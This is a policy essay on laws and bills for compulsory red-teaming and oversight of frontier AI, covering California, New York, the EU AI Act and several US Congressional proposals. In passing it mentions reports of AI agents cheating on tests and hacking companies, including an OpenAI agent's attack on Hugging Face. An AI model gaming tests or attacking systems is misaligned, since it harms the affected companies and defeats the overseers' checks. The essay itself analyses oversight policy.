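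California has imposed reporting duties on AI developers since January 2026 under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside testers. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part. They normally have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state's emergency office. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

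SB 53 doesn't require outside testing or give government red teams access to models. A developer would still comply if it truthfully reported that no outsider had tested its model. The law may still encourage testing, because few companies would want to publish such an admission, and a company that lies about its tests risks a penalty.

New York's RAISE Act is similar in its final form and applies from January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that ban away before the law took effect.

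State legislators behind such laws think recent events have strengthened their case. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), they called reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies "a warning shot to us all". But several proposals in Congress would override state AI laws, at least temporarily, so the duties these laws impose could disappear before anyone has learned how well they work.

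### Europe's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act directly requires developers to attack their own general-purpose models if those models have *systemic risk*, meaning their abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can add other models. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

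The Act doesn't specify how much adversarial testing is enough. The Code of Practice, which the Commission received from independent experts in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Developers that sign it agree to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and, in general, to have qualified outsiders evaluate the model. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable because good testers are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help train more.

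Signing the code is voluntary, but companies have a duty to test whether or not they sign. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it is following the law.

If the Commission doubts a developer's account, it can ask for documents. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A warning from the Act's scientific panel can also prompt an evaluation. The Commission may ask for access through a programming interface or for more intrusive access, including to the source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or ignores such an order faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual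 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are of limited use for red-teaming because the Act does not make developers wait for the Commission's approval before release. Suppose a company releases a model and sends in its risk report the same day. If the report shows that nobody tested the model's ability to attack power stations, the Commission can demand an evaluation, but customers will be using the model while officials arrange it. If the model is open, people may already have copied its weights, so an order to withdraw it would achieve little.

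The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could only start enforcing them in August 2026. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act mainly concerned delays to the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, and it did not propose dropping the testing duty. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced a compulsory evaluation or a fine for a general-purpose model. Four months is too short to conclude that it never will, particularly since regulators usually start with questions and private pressure. Until the Commission conducts a compulsory evaluation, developers can only guess how thorough an official test would be.

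### Bills to make American testing compulsory

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and bar developers of the most advanced systems from releasing them unless they took part. A developer that broke the rule would pay at least $1 million a day. The department already has secure laboratories and nuclear expertise, so it is a sensible choice for some of the work, though less obviously for cyber or fraud testing. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* reports that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026.

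Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would give the NSA the leading role. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan* (Curi, 2026) reports that his Secure A.I. Development Act of July 2026 would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment. Developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A developer that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available.

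Having the weights would give the NSA's testers far more access than most testers have now. But every developer would have to make another copy of its most valuable secret, and one agency would hold all those copies. Letting testers work on the developer's own machines would avoid that. The three-week period is also short. On a timetable like the one sketched earlier for a 30-day review, it would end before specialists had finished attacking the model by hand, and the developer would have no time to repair anything.

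On 29 September, the day of the Joint Commitment, Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The attempt therefore gives little indication of how many senators would have voted for the bill. Warner promised to keep pushing for it.

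A bipartisan group of senators had been negotiating a draft bill that would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Trump opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called agreement "elusive".

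### Putting the American centre into law

The proposal with the widest recorded support comes from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), introduced on 18 June, would give the Commerce Department's testing centre a basis in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 a week later.

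The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the current budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, which would have given the centre slightly more funding than its British counterpart. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew one to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress must vote later to provide the money.

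If passed, the bill would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre or quietly give its work to someone else. But its reported terms do not oblige developers to give the centre anything, so the centre could gain a permanent office and a larger budget and still depend on developers to share their models voluntarily.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already drafted a broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined the centre's legal basis with audits of developers and a three-year override of state AI laws, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the effort but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", which it said could expose trade secrets (ArcaMax).

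### Licensed verifiers

Obernolte's later *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 22 July 2026, is meant to make private audits trustworthy, and it would place more duties on larger developers. A company that has trained a frontier model, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a yearly outside audit of whether it had followed its own safety plan. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need continuing assessment by a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the plan itself was good enough.

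The Joint Commitment lacks that second judgement. If a company's plan calls for one afternoon of red-teaming before each release, an auditor would confirm that the session took place, while a verifier could report that it was far too little.

The bill addresses several ways paid testers go wrong. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their sources of funding. They would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and describe any important limits on their access. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would fix, and the verifier another seven to say whether that was adequate. Assessments would also cover models the developer uses only internally, which tests tied to a release date miss.

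A verifier could lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to be unsafe, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored it. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, so that after an accident they can show they had warned about it. The bill protects them from nearly all lawsuits, which reduces that temptation but also removes one of the usual penalties for careless work.

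The standard would also be difficult for them to apply. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines partly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A red team can measure how often a model helps with a dangerous step, but deciding how much benefit, such as cheaper software or faster drug research, would make up for that danger is a political choice, and a private company would make it first.

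The threshold of 10^26 operations may also become too high. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model could eventually be trained with fewer operations. The bill requires officials to consider efficiency gains when they review the threshold, but allows them only to raise it.

The scheme would also be slow to start. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the department would have until late August to write its rules. If it licensed the first verifier three months later, developers would have another year to hire one, and the first report could be due as late as May 2029. If developers kept releasing models at their 2026 pace, they would release several generations in that time.

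### The power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. The order would name the model, describe the danger and set out what the developer must do to have it lifted. A final order would need a written statement of the facts. It would normally also cover versions retrained from the same weights, so a company couldn't escape it by slightly changing the model and renaming it.

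The secretary would decide after consulting an official responsible for AI security, but would not need that official's agreement. A politician could therefore ignore a good test or act on a bad one, though a court and the public could at least examine the written reasons.

The US government has already taken models off the market without a law like the FRONTIER Act and without publishing evidence, when it used export controls against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Opponents of the bill can fairly object to giving officials a new power, but the government can already compel American developers, and the bill's procedure would be much clearer than what happened to Anthropic.

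### What refusal would cost

A duty to test has little effect if a company can ignore it cheaply. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover withholds a required test, report or model for 90 days, and officials count this as one violation.

| Scheme | What triggers the duty | Penalty after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | Signing the pledge | None announced |
| California's SB 53 | A new frontier model, a safety incident or a yearly review | Up to $1 million |
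| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar events | Up to $1 million the first time |
| Warner's July bill | Plans to release a frontier model | At least $9 million |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer's size | Up to $90 million |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Release of an advanced model | At least $90 million |
| EU AI Act | A systemic-risk model and a Commission request | Up to $600 million |

This company takes in about $55 million a day. The minimum fine in Warner's bill would equal about four hours of its revenue, $90 million in fines would equal less than two days, and the largest European fine would equal 11 days. A company that expected to lose a month of sales by waiting for a test might rationally pay any of these fines, so the power to restrict or withdraw a product probably matters more. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the EU Act both include some version of this power, and the FRONTIER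 Act would let the attorney general ask a court to order compliance.

Lawsuits could add to the cost of poor testing. OpenAI already faces a class action over its agent's attack on Hugging Face, and the plaintiffs argue that the agent's autonomy is no defence. According to a New York Times report that Duball cites, OpenAI had ignored its own staff's security concerns months before the attack. If courts regularly made developers pay for such damage, companies would have a strong reason to test properly without a government order. But courts act after the harm is done, and a company can't compensate the victims of a very large catastrophe.

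### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Some calls for compulsory testing come from companies that would be subject to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

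Blocking training is a bigger step than blocking a release, because nobody can red-team a model that doesn't exist yet. Officials would have to judge from tests of the previous model, early versions of the new one and the company's plans. They would sometimes stop a harmless project or let a dangerous one through. The argument for accepting those errors is that a model can do damage inside the company before its release, as the incidents of 2026 showed.

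David Sacks, who had fought the 90-day review in May, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. Large companies can often gain from regulation. If a full assessment cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales and 40% at one with $50 million.

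That argument is weaker against rules that apply only to the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would not inspect the smaller company, and Amodei's proposals are for frontier laboratories, which include Anthropic. A compulsory wait would also hurt the leading developer most, since its competitors could use the time to catch up. Sacks's charge is stronger when applied to who writes the tests. The leading companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models, and a small office that relied on them for advice could easily adopt a standard that suited their products and ruled out a rival's approach, such as open weights.

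Another plan would involve industry from the start. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, and that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act.

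The comparison with stockbrokers is useful if it includes the government's role. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join the private authority, which can fine or expel them, and a federal commission supervises that authority. A body that AI companies could leave whenever a test went badly would be much more like the Joint Commitment than like financial regulation.

### Does compulsion produce worse tests?

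The clearest advantage of compulsory testing is that it reaches companies that don't want to take part. Developers that volunteer are presumably more confident in their models, or more worried about their reputations, than those that don't. A government that tests only volunteers may therefore spend its time on the safer part of the market. Compulsion would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the law is hard to enforce against a foreign developer that posts its model weights online and has no office or customers in the country.

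The usual objection to compulsory testing is that companies will do the least the law allows. This is a serious concern because airport security before 2001 worked much like that, with fines tied to a test that screening companies knew in advance. The same could happen with AI if a law required only "adversarial testing", since a developer could then report only how its model did against old public attacks. The 2025 study of hijacked agents showed how misleading such a figure can be.

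But that problem comes from freezing the test, and a voluntary standard can freeze it too. The Joint Commitment could produce a polished audit that never changes. Legislators can avoid much of the problem by giving testers powers and letting them choose the attacks. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, since a verifier has to explain how its methods will keep up and can lose its licence if they become obsolete. Developers would then complain, with some justification, that they couldn't know in advance what would count as passing. A regulator could respond by publishing the kinds of attacker it will imitate, but not the attacks themselves.

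Compulsion may do more harm to cooperation than to the tests themselves. A law probably could not make engineers as helpful as OpenAI's were to UK AISI's testers in 2025. A company facing a fine would probably send a lawyer to the meetings and answer only the question asked. This risk is greatest where the same office both helps and punishes the developer. Britain could reduce it by leaving UK AISI as it is and giving a separate regulator the power to require a minimum test of any company that refuses to work with the institute.

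### Speed and staying power

Voluntary schemes can start faster. The Joint Commitment's signatories are due to have auditors 93 days after signing. The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until two years later. Johnson complained that the technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House AI task force. That is a reason to keep test methods out of statutes, and perhaps to pass a short law soon rather than wait for a perfect one.

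Voluntary testing can end as quickly as it starts. In September 2026, a request from the White House was enough to keep new models from Britain's testers, despite their agreement with the developers. The six companies could drop the Joint Commitment just as easily. They would be most likely to do so when a rival was about to overtake them and a test had found something expensive to fix, which is when the test would be most useful.

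Compulsory duties don't always last either. Biden's executive order requiring developers to report their red-team results lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it. New York's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models never took effect. A duty's legal form matters as much as its penalty, since a president can revoke an executive order alone, while repealing an act of Congress takes a majority in both houses and usually the president's signature.
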